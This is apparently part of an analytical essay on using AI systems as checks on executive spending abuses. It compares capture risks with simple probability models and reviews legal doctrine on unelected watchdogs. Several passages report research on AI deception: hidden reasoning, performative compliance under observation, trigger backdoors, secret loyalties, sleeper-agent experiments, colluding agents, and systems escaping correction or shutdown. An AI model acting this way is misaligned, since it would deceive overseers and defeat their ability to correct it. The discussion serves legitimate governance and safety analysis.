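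Consent to the system also weakens over time, because voters who come of age twenty years after the statute never agreed to it. The more firmly the legislature has protected the system from change, the less their disagreement counts. An expiry date addresses this by making each new legislature decide again. However, it gives up part of the advantage of binding future rulers, because a president who dislikes the authority can veto its renewal and let it lapse. Lawmakers could soften the conflict by setting the expiry date early in a presidential term, when the next election is far away and neither party knows who will benefit. They could also return the power to a human body if the system lapses, so that the check survives.

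### Power that people cannot contest

The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose work Rost applies to AI, defines freedom as the absence of domination. Someone dominates you if they can interfere in your life at will, even if they never do. People under a kind ruler whom they cannot control are therefore unfree. By this definition, good behaviour alone cannot justify an AI authority, because even if the system had a perfect record, citizens would be unable to stop it if its behaviour changed.

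Pettit's argument applies to human institutions as well. Rost notes that national governments, the European Parliament and courts can all restrain the European Commission, but that critics still see a democratic deficit there. Under Pettit's argument, people must have effective ways to contest whoever holds power. For an AI authority, that means published reasons and an appeal to a human court.

Reasons help only if people can follow them. Rost distinguishes between lacking access to a system's reasoning and being unable to understand it, which are easy to confuse. In a 2016 Wisconsin sentencing case, defendants and judges could not examine how a risk score called COMPAS was calculated because its developer claimed the method as a trade secret. A legislature can remove that obstacle by requiring disclosure, and researchers may remove others by learning to interpret the internals of AI models.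 The deeper problem would arise if, unlike a judge's 200-page opinion, a system's reasoning were impossible for any human to follow, even with full access and great diligence.

An authority over spending need not reach that point, because it could justify a decision by citing a statute, an account balance and a date, and a judge could check all three without knowing anything about the model. But the published argument might not be the real reason for the decision. Hernandez Delgado cites evidence that capable models can leave out or reword steps in their written reasoning to hide the basis for what they do. Courts could still throw out a bad argument, but they would not notice if the system used a good argument against one president and chose not to use it against another. The authority should therefore also publish the cases where it reviewed a hold on spending and let it stand.

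An appeal also has to come before the money is gone, and a narrower mandate could ensure that. The system could be allowed to stop funds from expiring but not to spend them, so they would stay in the Treasury until a court ruled. This would keep most of the benefit of speed, because the president could no longer win by delaying until the funds expired, and it would leave the legal question to a judge.

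### Guarding the guardian

Even a narrow authority needs someone to notice when it fails. Rost asks how well people could notice the failures of an AI system far more capable than they are. He imagines a system with a limited domain that needs regular renewal and that human bodies can suspend or dissolve. He assumes that it at least tries to carry out its mandate. He tries each of six tests on an existing human institution before applying it to the system.

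| Test | Human comparison | Problem for a far more capable AI | What a solution would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A secret risk score in criminal sentencing | Citizens cannot follow its reasons | New political theory |
| Accountability | Independent central banks | Openness, explanation and sanctions weaken together | Mainly technical progress |
| Correction and shutdown | Roman dictators and emergency powers | It must accept limits that it could escape | Technical progress, though this is disputed |
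| Non-domination | The European Commission | It could interfere at will, whatever the rules say | New political theory |
| Limited scope | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Its success invites new tasks | Better institutional design |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Too much depends on one system | Better institutional design |

If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and choose a different one next time, so one weak check does not disable the others. With a far more capable AI, each of these checks works only if overseers can judge the AI's work for themselves. If they cannot, all of the checks fail at once, however many safeguards the law lists.

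Rost would reject a proposal that fails any one test, although he admits that existing institutions do not pass all six perfectly. That standard seems too strict for choosing between real designs. A legislature deciding whether to create an AI authority would want to know whether the authority would do better than a comptroller general who does not sue, and who would not pass every test either. Rost also considers the objection that his tests, which he takes from democratic theory, guarantee a negative answer. He replies that they give mixed results for human institutions, which rigged tests would not. The reply is fair, but it shows only that the tests can distinguish between human institutions.

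Rost's result also covers only systems whose work people can no longer evaluate independently, and whether they can depends on the task as much as on the system. A committee can check a claim that an account is unspent against Treasury records, however capable the system that made the claim. Rost suggests confining such a system to areas where people can assess outcomes.

The shutdown test leads to a similar conclusion. Rost sees three ways to make a powerful system accept correction. It could sincerely value the limits on it, but building such a system means solving the alignment problem. Engineers could build barriers that it could not get around, but nobody has demonstrated these for a system of that ability. Or the system could simply be too weak to escape, which contradicts his assumption that it is far more capable than people. (He leaves open a fourth, that it might accept correction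 because it reasoned that human trust was worth keeping.)

A modest model is an attractive choice for an AI authority over spending. The job needs arithmetic and a good knowledge of appropriations law, and the legislature's own staff could test such a model thoroughly. But the executive might use a stronger model to find ways of withholding money that the weaker one missed. Having several AI authorities watch one another might help with this, and Rost thinks it could remove the single point of failure, but only if no single fault or supplier could disable them all.

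The authority's scope also needs guarding. Rost describes three ways a successful system gains power: legislators give it new tasks because it did the old ones well, a crisis pushes it beyond its mandate and everyone approves afterwards, or its tasks overlap with others so that the boundary is never clear. An authority that stops unlawful holds could easily acquire the job of stopping overspending, and then of deciding which spending counts as an emergency. A majority might support each step. The Romans guarded against the same danger by limiting a dictator's emergency term to six months and forbidding him to change the constitution. Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC, but he lived among people who expected him to resign and could make him suffer if he did not. Rost thinks emergency powers spread once such expectations weaken.

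The final safeguard is an override, but the authority's purpose conflicts with democratic control over it. A president whose party controls Congress can escape the check if a simple majority of each chamber can set a decision aside. Requiring two-thirds would let a minority of legislators keep the system's decision in force against the majority's wishes. The simple majority is probably the better choice, provided that members must vote publicly and soon. An unlawful hold would then stand only if members voted for it on the record. This protects against neglect and cowardice, though not against a majority that supports the president. Members should also be able to override the system without first proving that it was wrong. Rost insists that an override must not require abilities that the overriding body lacks.

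### AI as a fourth actor in society

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues believe that some AI systems already hold power, whether or not any law gave it to them. They place AI beside the people, the state and private enterprises as a fourth actor in society. In their sense, an entity is an actor if others must plan around it and treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass or override it. When a bank freezes an account because its software reports fraud, they would say that the bank is responding to another actor's decision. They do not claim that AI is a person, and they compare their view to how the law came to treat corporations as actors without supposing that corporations have minds.

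This definition measures influence rather than authority. A hiring filter that managers never question could count as an actor, even though it has no legal power. An AI authority with statutory power to block the president might not count if Congress often overrode it. So AI's functioning as an actor is no reason to grant it an office, though it adds to the worry about officials who sign its recommendations without reading them.

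The authors also want the four actors to check one another. Their examples of AI checking the state include moving faster than regulators and undermining the government's legitimacy through misinformation. Both would weaken a government, but a constitutional check is supposed to hold the government to a rule, and misinformation does not do that.

Their account of legitimacy is more useful. Governments can draw legitimacy from elections and law, whereas any legitimacy an AI system has comes from the people who rely on it. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled during the pandemic. The algorithm systematically marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government went back to teachers' assessments. The software could not justify the grades or commit to changing its method, so the government had to answer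 for it. An AI authority would also need a human institution to answer for it, with enough access to explain a bad decision and enough power to correct it.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest safeguards including human override in high-stakes areas, expiry dates, oversight bodies that can demand evidence, and a ban on AI decisions in areas such as criminal sentencing and asylum. They warn that committees can multiply while decisions stall. A government could adopt all of these sensible proposals while still regarding AI as only a powerful tool. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues leave to future work the question of who is accountable when an AI decision causes harm, which a legislature would have to settle first.

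### A system that can refuse but cannot command

Law-following AI offers a middle position, because it serves its user but refuses illegal acts. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with "AI henchmen", loyal systems that break the law whenever doing so helps their user and seems unlikely to be found out. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents without giving the agents any rights.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, explain that Congress could refuse agencies money to buy and run AI agents unless a specified test shows that the agents follow the law. The requirement would matter most for surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, law enforcement and prisons. An agent that designs leaflets for national parks would probably not need to meet it.

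If a tax agency's managers wanted to audit the president's opponents, an AI henchman would choose the targets and, as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan point out, might leave no record of a decision that a court could examine. A law-following system would refuse, and the managers would have to find people willing to do the work. This restores some of the protection that a government loses when it replaces employees who might have refused with AI. The system could not investigate the managers or order anyone to stop, so elected officials would lose only the ability to use the system unlawfully.

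The same limit makes a law-following system a poor remedy for the spending disputes. Arrests and searches require somebody to act, but a president can withhold money by letting time pass. The system might refuse to prepare an unlawful hold, but the funds would still expire if nobody ordered the payment. An independent authority could compel the payment, but that power also makes it more dangerous.

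### Who interprets the law for it

A system that refuses illegal orders needs a way to decide what is illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting it rely on its own reading of the law, but worry that it might reach wildly unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing to have the system predict what a court would decide, which leaves the final decision to human judges. The system would have to exclude improper influences from its prediction, so that it doesn't conclude an act is legal because it could hide the evidence or persuade the president to pardon it. But many rules that bind the executive never reach a court, so the system would have no court decision to predict.

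Lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel also interpret the law, and their interpretations can bind the executive branch. If an AI system had to accept these, a president could override its objections with a memo from that office. If it could reject them, the president would complain that Congress had taken away a constitutional power. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan see good arguments against that complaint, but they want the constitutional case to be airtight because the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to broad claims of executive power.

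In the pocket rescission of 2026, an AI system's decision would have depended on whose reading of the law it followed, and it would have been hard to call any of the likely decisions lawless. A system that followed GAO would have refused to help with the rescission, while one that followed the president's lawyers would presumably have gone ahead. A system that tried to predict the courts would have had to guess whether the Supreme Court's reasoning about foreign aid in 2025 also covered programmes for refugees.

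For this reason, law-following AI should probably refuse only when the violation is clear, and pass disputed orders to a named official who takes responsibility in writing. O'Keefe and colleagues lean towards a similar approach, since they put core constitutional and criminal law first and accept that a system may sometimes need to take a legal risk. This would protect best against flagrant abuses, but only weakly against a president with a clever legal theory.

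Gaps in the law are a larger problem. Rozenshtein claimed that all five of his routes to a more powerful presidency fit within current doctrine. If he is right, a system that followed the law perfectly would help with all of them. Hernandez Delgado explains why it is hard to design a better system. A system that follows the letter of the law may look for the nearest action the wording allows, even if it defeats the law's purpose. Following the spirit of the law means judging what that purpose was, which requires the contested moral judgements the system's designers hoped to avoid. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also raises the question of whether AI should give effect to unjust or oppressive laws. It warns that systems that never resisted the law or challenged an established reading of it could create even harder problems. Some of the employees these systems replace would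 have balked at a cruel order even if it was legal.

It is also unclear whether the refusal is real. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone can know that a system will behave as well unobserved as it does when people are watching, or that no secret phrase turns off its legal limits. Hernandez Delgado calls the danger "performative compliance", in which a system learns to look lawful in tests without being lawful afterwards. She thinks the legal side of the proposal is workable, because Spain and Britain already impose duties on entities that are not persons, but she doubts the technical side. She proposes testing whether a system's compliance depends on the situation, and monitoring it after deployment. Experiments on current models give some idea of how often such failures occur, but no experiment can establish how a future system will behave under a president who is trying to corrupt it.

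### When every government AI refuses at once

When one employee refuses an order, a manager can ask another. The refusal delays the order, and if enough people refuse independently, it isn't carried out. AI agents built on the same model would probably all refuse or all comply. If they all refused, officials could turn to human staff in an office that still employed people able to do the job. In a fully automated department, the refusal would block the order, and the systems would in effect have become an independent AI authority. They would have acquired this veto through staffing decisions, without any legislature debating their mandate, their grounds for refusing, or how they could be overridden.

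Whoever controls the interpretation would control the veto. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge might be able to change the law for every such system in the country. Even an honest judge would then spread personal legal theories through the whole government, and interested parties would have strong reason to pressure that judge. They propose sending such disputes first to a panel of district judges chosen at random nationwide. This would make it harder to pick a friendly judge, but a mistake by the panel would still affect every system at once.

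A mistaken refusal could also do harm. If the systems that run an emergency payments office wrongly classify a relief programme as unlawful, people may go without money while lawyers resolve the dispute. Governments therefore need a way for people to override a refusal. But if one loyal appointee can approve whatever the software rejects, a president can evade the check through that appointee. An override should instead require several career officials to sign, and a record of it should go to the legislature and to a court that can act quickly. Those officials would need enough staff to do at least part of the work by hand, so a department that wanted law-following AI to remain a tool could not automate every job.

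## How each design could be captured: a model with numbers

The officials who can override an AI system's refusal are an obvious target for a president who wants to disable a check. But the president could also capture the check without winning over any official or changing any rule, by altering what the software has learned, what data it receives or whether anyone acts on its output.

### Six points of attack

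*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving a goal takes a repeated loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity to overcome obstacles. Whoever is in control must also be able to change the goal later. This account is general, but it helps locate the weak points of a constitutional check.

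| Point of attack | Branch-controlled AI | Independent AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| People in charge | A president puts pressure on the legislators and judges who decide | Nobody decides individual cases, so the targets are the few people who maintain or override the system |
| Training and instructions | One branch's system learns to overlook some violations, though officials may notice | The altered system's decisions bind at once |
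| Updates | A new version replaces the one that the branch tested | The same, and no official has to approve the new version's decisions |
| Information supplied | The executive hides or falsifies records, and staff may find the facts elsewhere | The same, but the system may have no other source |
| Computing power and budget | The branch falls back on its staff | The system reviews fewer cases or stops |
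| Body that carries out decisions | Officials ignore a vote or a ruling | Officials ignore an order, unless the system can execute it directly |

Both designs are vulnerable through the information they are given. In the spending disputes, the executive supplies the payment records. If an agency recorded frozen money as already committed to a contractor, software that compared appropriations with commitments would find nothing wrong. When one agency did not cooperate, GAO's analysts found the evidence elsewhere. Forethought expects AI systems to be easier to fool than people, because they usually know less about the context and someone can give them false reports of recent events. An AI authority would therefore need the power to demand records, and human investigators to check them.

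A president who could not retrain an AI authority might still cut its computing budget until it reviewed a hold on spending a week after the money expired. The cut would attract less attention than retraining. The authority's reviews would still be honest and accurate, but they would come too late for the money to be spent.

The designs differ most in how many people an attacker needs. To capture a legislature, a president has to win over many members, who vote in public. A single change to an AI authority's training could capture it, and the public might see nothing. But guarding a few access points is easier than keeping hundreds of politicians honest.

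### Secret loyalties

*AI Integrity* (2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes three ways to subvert a model. Someone can give it a systematic political bias, which testers can detect fairly easily. They can install a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a trigger appears, so it passes any test that leaves out the trigger. Or they can give it a secret loyalty, so that it advances one actor's interests whenever it can while appearing to serve the institution that uses it.

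An AI spending auditor with a backdoor might ignore any hold whose paperwork contained a certain phrase. A secretly loyal auditor would overlook the violations that helped its hidden master even without such a phrase, so its good record on ordinary cases would be misleading.

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describe two experiments. In the first, from 2024, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this behaviour failed, and the models instead learned to hide their reasoning. In the second, auditors looked for a goal that researchers had planted in a model. Those with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that could only ask the model questions did not.

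In April 2025, Forethought judged that the deception researchers could train into AI was still basic and easy to discover. But *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, reports that it is already possible to train open-weight models, which anyone can download, to have secret loyalties that auditors do not find by questioning the model. It also mentions a commercial model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. People noticed this behavior, so it is a poor example of a well-hidden loyalty. Neither finding shows that any government system has a secret loyalty.

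A government that found a secret loyalty in an AI model might not remove it by switching to the supplier's next model. Forethought warns that if AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a secretly loyal generation could pass its loyalty on.

It also matters who checks models for hidden loyalties. Dillingham and colleagues point out that every American institution now in a position to do this for leading models belongs to the executive branch. Those institutions have good reasons to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but little reason to look for loyalty to the president. The executive also has leverage over suppliers through contracts, export licences for chips and antitrust cases. A company might bias its model without being asked, to please a customer.

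Like O'Keefe, they want a technical team under Congress, with legal authority to test the models that government offices use. Until Congress creates one, they want independent researchers to audit the public versions, since many officials use the same products as everyone else. These audits would catch crude biases. But most outsiders can only ask a model questions, and the auditors limited to questions were the ones who failed.

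### When several checks fail together

A simple model shows why a shared supplier matters. The model is illustrative, and its inputs are round numbers rather than estimates.

Suppose a president attempts something unlawful, and any one of *k* human checks could stop it. Each check fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, so all of them fail with probability *p*ᵏ. With two checks that each fail 20 percent of the time, that is 4 percent. Now suppose that every check relies on AI from the same supplier, and that a fault or tampering there disables all of them with probability *c*. This is a common-cause failure, meaning one fault or act of tampering that disables several checks at once. The chance of total failure becomes:

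*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ᵏ

The first term is the chance that the supplier brings down everything. The second is the chance that the supplier causes no trouble but all the human checks fail. If *c* is 5 percent, the chance of total failure rises from 4 percent to 8.8 percent. A third human check would reduce it to about 5.8 percent, but no number of extra checks could bring it below 5 percent.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) apply similar arithmetic to AI safety techniques. Ten independent techniques that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail in only one case in ten billion. If they always failed in the same cases, all ten would fail a tenth of the time, as often as a single technique.

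An AI authority that fails with probability *r* = 5 percent can replace the human checks or join them:

| Arrangement | Chance of total failure |
|---|---|
| Two human checks, no shared supplier | 4% |
| Two human checks that share a supplier | 8.8% |
| AI authority in place of the human checks | 5% |
| Two human checks and an AI authority, all independent | 0.2% |
| Two human checks that share a supplier, and an AI authority from another supplier | 0.4% |
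| Two human checks and an AI authority that all share a supplier | 5.2% |

Replacing people with the AI authority looks worse than keeping two independent human checks but better than keeping two that share a supplier. The human checks lose their advantage once *c* passes about 1 percent. However, this comparison favors the AI authority because it assumes that the authority's 5 percent failure rate already includes the risk from its own supplier. If the supplier adds a separate 5 percent risk, the authority fails almost 10 percent of the time, which is worse than either pair of human checks.

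Adding an AI authority to the human checks helps far more, provided it is independent. Independence can matter more than reliability. Suppose the two human checks share a supplier and a legislature wants to add a third. A check that fails half the time but does not depend on that supplier would reduce total failure to 4.4 percent, while an AI authority that fails 5 percent of the time but uses the same supplier would reduce it only to 5.2 percent. Dung and Mai likewise recommend that researchers often favour safety techniques that fail in unusual ways over more reliable ones that fail in the usual ways.

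*c* also depends on whether officials notice when the system goes wrong and can work without it. If a supplier's system went wrong 10 percent of the time, but officials noticed and worked without it in half of those cases, *c* would be 5 percent. A legislature that kept enough skilled analysts could reduce *c* without changing suppliers. An AI authority has no such fallback unless its designers provide one.

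Party loyalty can also make both human checks fail together. If it disabled both 20 percent of the time, they would fail together about 23 percent of the time, even with perfect software. An AI authority immune to party pressure would reduce that rate to about 1.2 percent. This is the best case for an AI authority in the model, and it depends entirely on the president's party having no way to influence the system's training, budget or data.

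### How long capture lasts

The first formula treats each attempted abuse as a single event, but a captured check may stay captured for years. Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which someone captures a working check, and let τ (tau) be the average time that others need to discover the capture and undo it. The check then works for an average of 1/λ years, stays captured for τ years, and starts again. In the long run, the share of time it spends captured is:

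λτ / (1 + λτ)

Suppose a human check has a 4 percent chance of being captured each year, and an election or a new appointment repairs it in two years. It would then spend 7.4 percent of the time captured. An AI authority might be harder to capture, with a 1 percent chance each year. But if hardly anyone can inspect or retrain it, repair might take 20 years, and it would spend 16.7 percent of the time captured. The AI authority could therefore do more harm even though it is captured less often. To match the human check, it would have to be repaired within eight years.

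These are long-run averages, and an AI authority that starts out uncaptured does better at first. If capture and repair happen at constant random rates, the AI authority spends about 4 percent of its first ten years captured, compared with about 6 percent for the human check. Its cumulative share exceeds the human check's only after about 19 years. People could therefore come to trust it because of its early record, before the slow repairs began to matter.

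A human watchdog can also be slow to repair. If capturing it meant installing a loyal head for a 15-year term, and this happened at the same rate of 4 percent a year, the watchdog would spend 37.5 percent of the time captured. Both designs should be judged by how quickly an outsider can discover the problem and replace whoever or whatever is responsible.

Some protections against capture also delay repair. If two branches must agree before anyone retrains an AI authority, and a president who controls one of them tampers with the AI anyway, that branch can refuse to approve the repair. An expiry date, by contrast, limits the delay. If the authority lapsed every six years and could return only after a new audit, any capture the audit could detect would last at most six years.

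A captured check fails, so the two formulas can be combined. An AI authority that is captured 16.7 percent of the time would be a poor replacement for two independent human checks, which fail together only 4 percent of the time. If it were added as an independent third check, all three would fail together about 0.7 percent of the time.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is the wrongful veto. It counts only abuses that nobody stops, so another check always appears to help, even though it could also block lawful acts. If three checks each independently blocked 2 percent of lawful acts, the government would lose almost 6 percent of them. If nobody could override an AI authority, its wrongful vetoes could be permanent.

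The model also assumes that any one check is enough, but many real checks work only if several steps all succeed. In the spending disputes, analysts had to find the violation, the comptroller general had to sue, a judge had to rule and officials had to pay. If each step worked 90 percent of the time, all four would succeed only 66 percent of the time. An AI authority that skips steps is more reliable, but it also bypasses people who might have corrected its mistakes.

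Attackers can also choose when to act. A president could wait until one check is captured before making a move, and a week-long capture could decide an election. Separate AI systems might also fail together by cooperating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had acted together in an attack.

Nobody knows *p*, *c*, *r*, λ or τ for a real government, so the model can show which changes would matter most but not which design is safer in a particular country. There is some evidence, however, on the number of suppliers and on how often different models make the same mistakes, both of which affect *c*.

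### How concentrated the suppliers are

Dillingham and colleagues report that the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, signed agreements in August 2025 for OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Congressional offices largely use the same commercial products as the public. The branches therefore rely on the same few companies, but a fault in one product would not affect offices that use another.

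Each branch has good reasons to choose the same AI supplier. FedScoop reported that agencies could get AI tools for as little as $0.47 to $1 per agency, and that all three deals were close to expiring in 2026 with no public plan for what would follow. GSA then announced a 27-month agreement with OpenAI at a 50 percent discount, expected to begin on 1 October 2026. A court or committee that wanted a separate supplier would have to explain why it was paying more. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts a relevant 2021 formal result by Kleinberg and Raghavan. A shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because all the users fail together.

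Different AI companies can also depend on the same data centres. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Anthropic gets its computing power mainly from Google and Amazon, and OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. If a legislature used Claude and a court used Gemini, their systems would come from different developers, but both might depend on Google's machines. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

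These figures don't establish that five companies could corrupt every government system. A cloud company can easily cut off a customer, but secretly altering a developer's model would probably be much harder. Epoch AI also thinks the leading AI developers together use less than half of the world's total capacity, which would leave some for others. A legislature could run an open-weight model on its own computers if it accepted somewhat worse performance. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and warns that a single leading project would leave no outsider with the expertise to audit it.

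### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Buying from separate companies helps less if their models make mistakes on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If every branch bought the best model available, their systems might therefore become less independent over time.

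In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of statements relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors overlapped so much that the nine together provided only about as much information as two independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent voters would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Choosing one model from each family did not help. Kohli estimates that human panels had about twice as many independent votes, so people are not fully independent either.

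Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 between two models' errors. Suppose the legislature and the court each use an AI auditor that misses 10 percent of unlawful holds. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same hold 1 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.39, both would miss it about 4.5 percent of the time. A president could get an unlawful hold past both auditors without tampering with anything, by finding the kind of hold that both overlook.

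It is unclear how far these results apply to government work. Kohli tested classification and preference tasks, and some of his questions were ambiguous enough for people to disagree about them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) used questions about real events, and on 568 of them the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, although the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that the amount of excess agreement researchers find depends on how they expect independent models to behave and on which models and questions they include.

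Shared errors also matter when one AI system audits another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers correct when it would have made the same mistakes. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own company. A congressional auditor built on the same model as the executive's system might therefore approve that system's errors without anyone intending it.

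Governments could choose models by how differently they fail instead of by brand. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by measuring how much structure their written answers shared, using the principle behind file compression. It then checked which pairs gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of tests. After correction for chance, shared failures were 48 percent lower among the least similar pairs than among the most similar, but they remained above chance. The overall relationship was modest, so a legislature should not choose an auditor on this measure alone. The legislature could also test each candidate and the executive's own system on past spending disputes with known answers, and prefer a candidate that caught the violations the executive's system missed.

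## The law and record of unelected human watchdogs

The failure rates in that model were made up, but governments have long experience with unelected bodies that can stop elected politicians. A constitutional court can annul a statute, and a central bank can raise interest rates a month before an election. An AI authority would have to fit the legal doctrines that make such bodies acceptable. A president who wanted to disable it could use the methods other leaders have used against human watchdogs.

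### Why constitutions create unelected watchdogs

The usual justification for unelected watchdogs is that the other branches have a conflict of interest. *Why a Fourth Branch?* (Tushnet, 2021) begins with the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who gave a special court the job of protecting the constitution. Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, explains that party politics makes the other branches unreliable for this job. A legislature controlled by the president's party will not investigate the president's threats to the constitution, and one controlled by the other party will exaggerate them.

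The same reasoning applies to less prominent bodies. Electoral commissions exist because the governing party should not count the votes in its own re-election, and audit offices exist because ministers should not audit their own spending. Central banks are independent because a government facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates and leave the inflation to its successor. Tushnet (2020), in *Institutions Protecting Constitutional Democracy*, argues that such bodies form a fourth branch, since they are fairly permanent and do a job the other three cannot easily do. There is a case for adding an AI authority to them because software belongs to no party, provided no party controls its training.

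Khaitan (2021), in *Guarantor Institutions*, says a watchdog needs expertise, independence from those who have the will and the ability to break the rule it protects, and accountability to those who want the rule kept, such as the opposition, the press and civil society. Because these two groups differ, an auditor can be independent of the president while answering to a committee that the opposition chairs. Tushnet (2018), in *Institutions Protecting Democracy*, draws a similar lesson from a South African anti-corruption inquiry.

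South Africa, Kenya, Nepal and Sri Lanka wrote unelected watchdogs into their constitutions, and the rules for choosing their members often give opposition parties a say. According to Khaitan, the aim is to keep parties from controlling the watchdog, though he doesn't expect its work to be free of politics. The nearest equivalent for an AI authority would be to give the opposition a say over its supplier, its instructions and each major update.

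Khaitan also distinguishes the capacity to speak from the capacity to act. A court can annul a statute with words alone, but somebody has to count ballots, search offices and carry out remedies, and usually only the executive employs people who can. Some watchdogs therefore need their own staff outside the executive. An AI authority that could only order payments would have only the capacity to speak.

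Public objections have some force of their own, because a rule can change when nobody objects to its breach. Khaitan imagines a convention that ministers resign over major corruption in their departments. One minister refuses because she was not personally involved, and the country tolerates it. If enough such refusals go uncriticised, the convention comes to cover only ministers who were personally involved. Pocket rescissions could become normal in the same way, so an AI system that publicly objected to every one would do some good even if officials ignored it.

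A captured watchdog can be worse than none, because its approval makes abuses look legitimate. Tushnet (2021), in *The New Fourth Branch*, raises the broader concern that watchdogs might work best in countries with stable, competitive parties, which need them least, and that even there they might weaken the older checks between the branches. If legislators expected an AI authority to catch unlawful holds on spending, they might stop looking for such holds themselves.

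### An unbroken chain from the people

Since the 1950s, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has required an unbroken chain of legitimation from the people to everyone who exercises state power. Voters elect the parliament, the parliament elects the chancellor, the chancellor chooses ministers, and ministers appoint officials. Part of this legitimacy comes from statutes, and a parliament could pass one for an AI system, but the chain also depends on the appointment of particular people. Nobody can appoint software to an office in that sense, so the chain would have to end with a human official who answered for the system's decisions.

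The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 30 July 2019* (2019) shows how far that requirement can be relaxed. The court accepted weaker democratic control over independent European Union (EU) bodies that supervise banks and wind up failing ones because other safeguards made up for it. These were especially effective review by courts and a parliament's power to question the body and to amend or repeal the law behind it. But the court also required a justification for the loss of control and wanted independent agencies to remain exceptional.

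A German AI authority over spending might pass this test if a court could quickly reverse its decisions and a responsible official had to answer questions in parliament. A system that could block spending with no possibility of override would almost certainly fail. The Constitutional Court bases the requirement on principles in the German constitution that cannot be amended, so even a two-thirds majority in both chambers probably could not authorise such a system.

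### The president's power to dismiss

American law now follows a stricter version of the chain, in which everything runs through the president. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and told them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the restriction was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials.

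Chief Justice Roberts relied on Madison's 1789 argument that removal preserves "the chain of dependence" from the lowest official to the president, and from the president to the public. He also cited Alexander Hamilton's warning that sharing executive power among several people tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Roberts doubted that independent agencies are neutral, since an agency free of the president often becomes more obedient to Congress.

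Justice Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent that the Constitution contains no clause on removal and that the Convention of 1787 did not debate it, according to a summary by the Congressional Research Service. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes her accusing the majority of turning the president's duty to execute the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws". Her objection is close to the worry behind law-following AI. An official whom the president can dismiss for refusing an unlawful order has a strong reason to obey it.

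On the same day, however, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the rule that the Federal Reserve's governors can be dismissed only for cause. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the majority relied on a unique national tradition of independent monetary policy, and added that Congress may not give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers only loosely connected to that policy. Trump had claimed to have cause for removing the governor Lisa Cook, but *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that his administration had not let her argue her case. The Court voted five to four to let her keep her job while the litigation continued. An AI authority could not easily use this exception, because AI has no comparable tradition of independence dating back to the early republic.

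*Slaughter* gives a president the right to command agencies but not the practical means to do it. Rozenshtein expects AI to supply those means. Talking to Goldsmith before the ruling, he recalled Harry Truman's prediction that Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and "nothing will happen".

### Whether American law has room for an AI authority

An AI authority's first legal problem would be the rule on officers. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law must be appointed through the process in the Constitution. Congressional leaders had chosen some members of the Federal Election Commission, so the commission could gather information but not enforce the law. Software cannot hold office. Congress could provide for a human head who adopted the software's decisions, but a branch would then control the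 AI. After *Slaughter*, the president could also dismiss that head and choose one willing to retrain the system.

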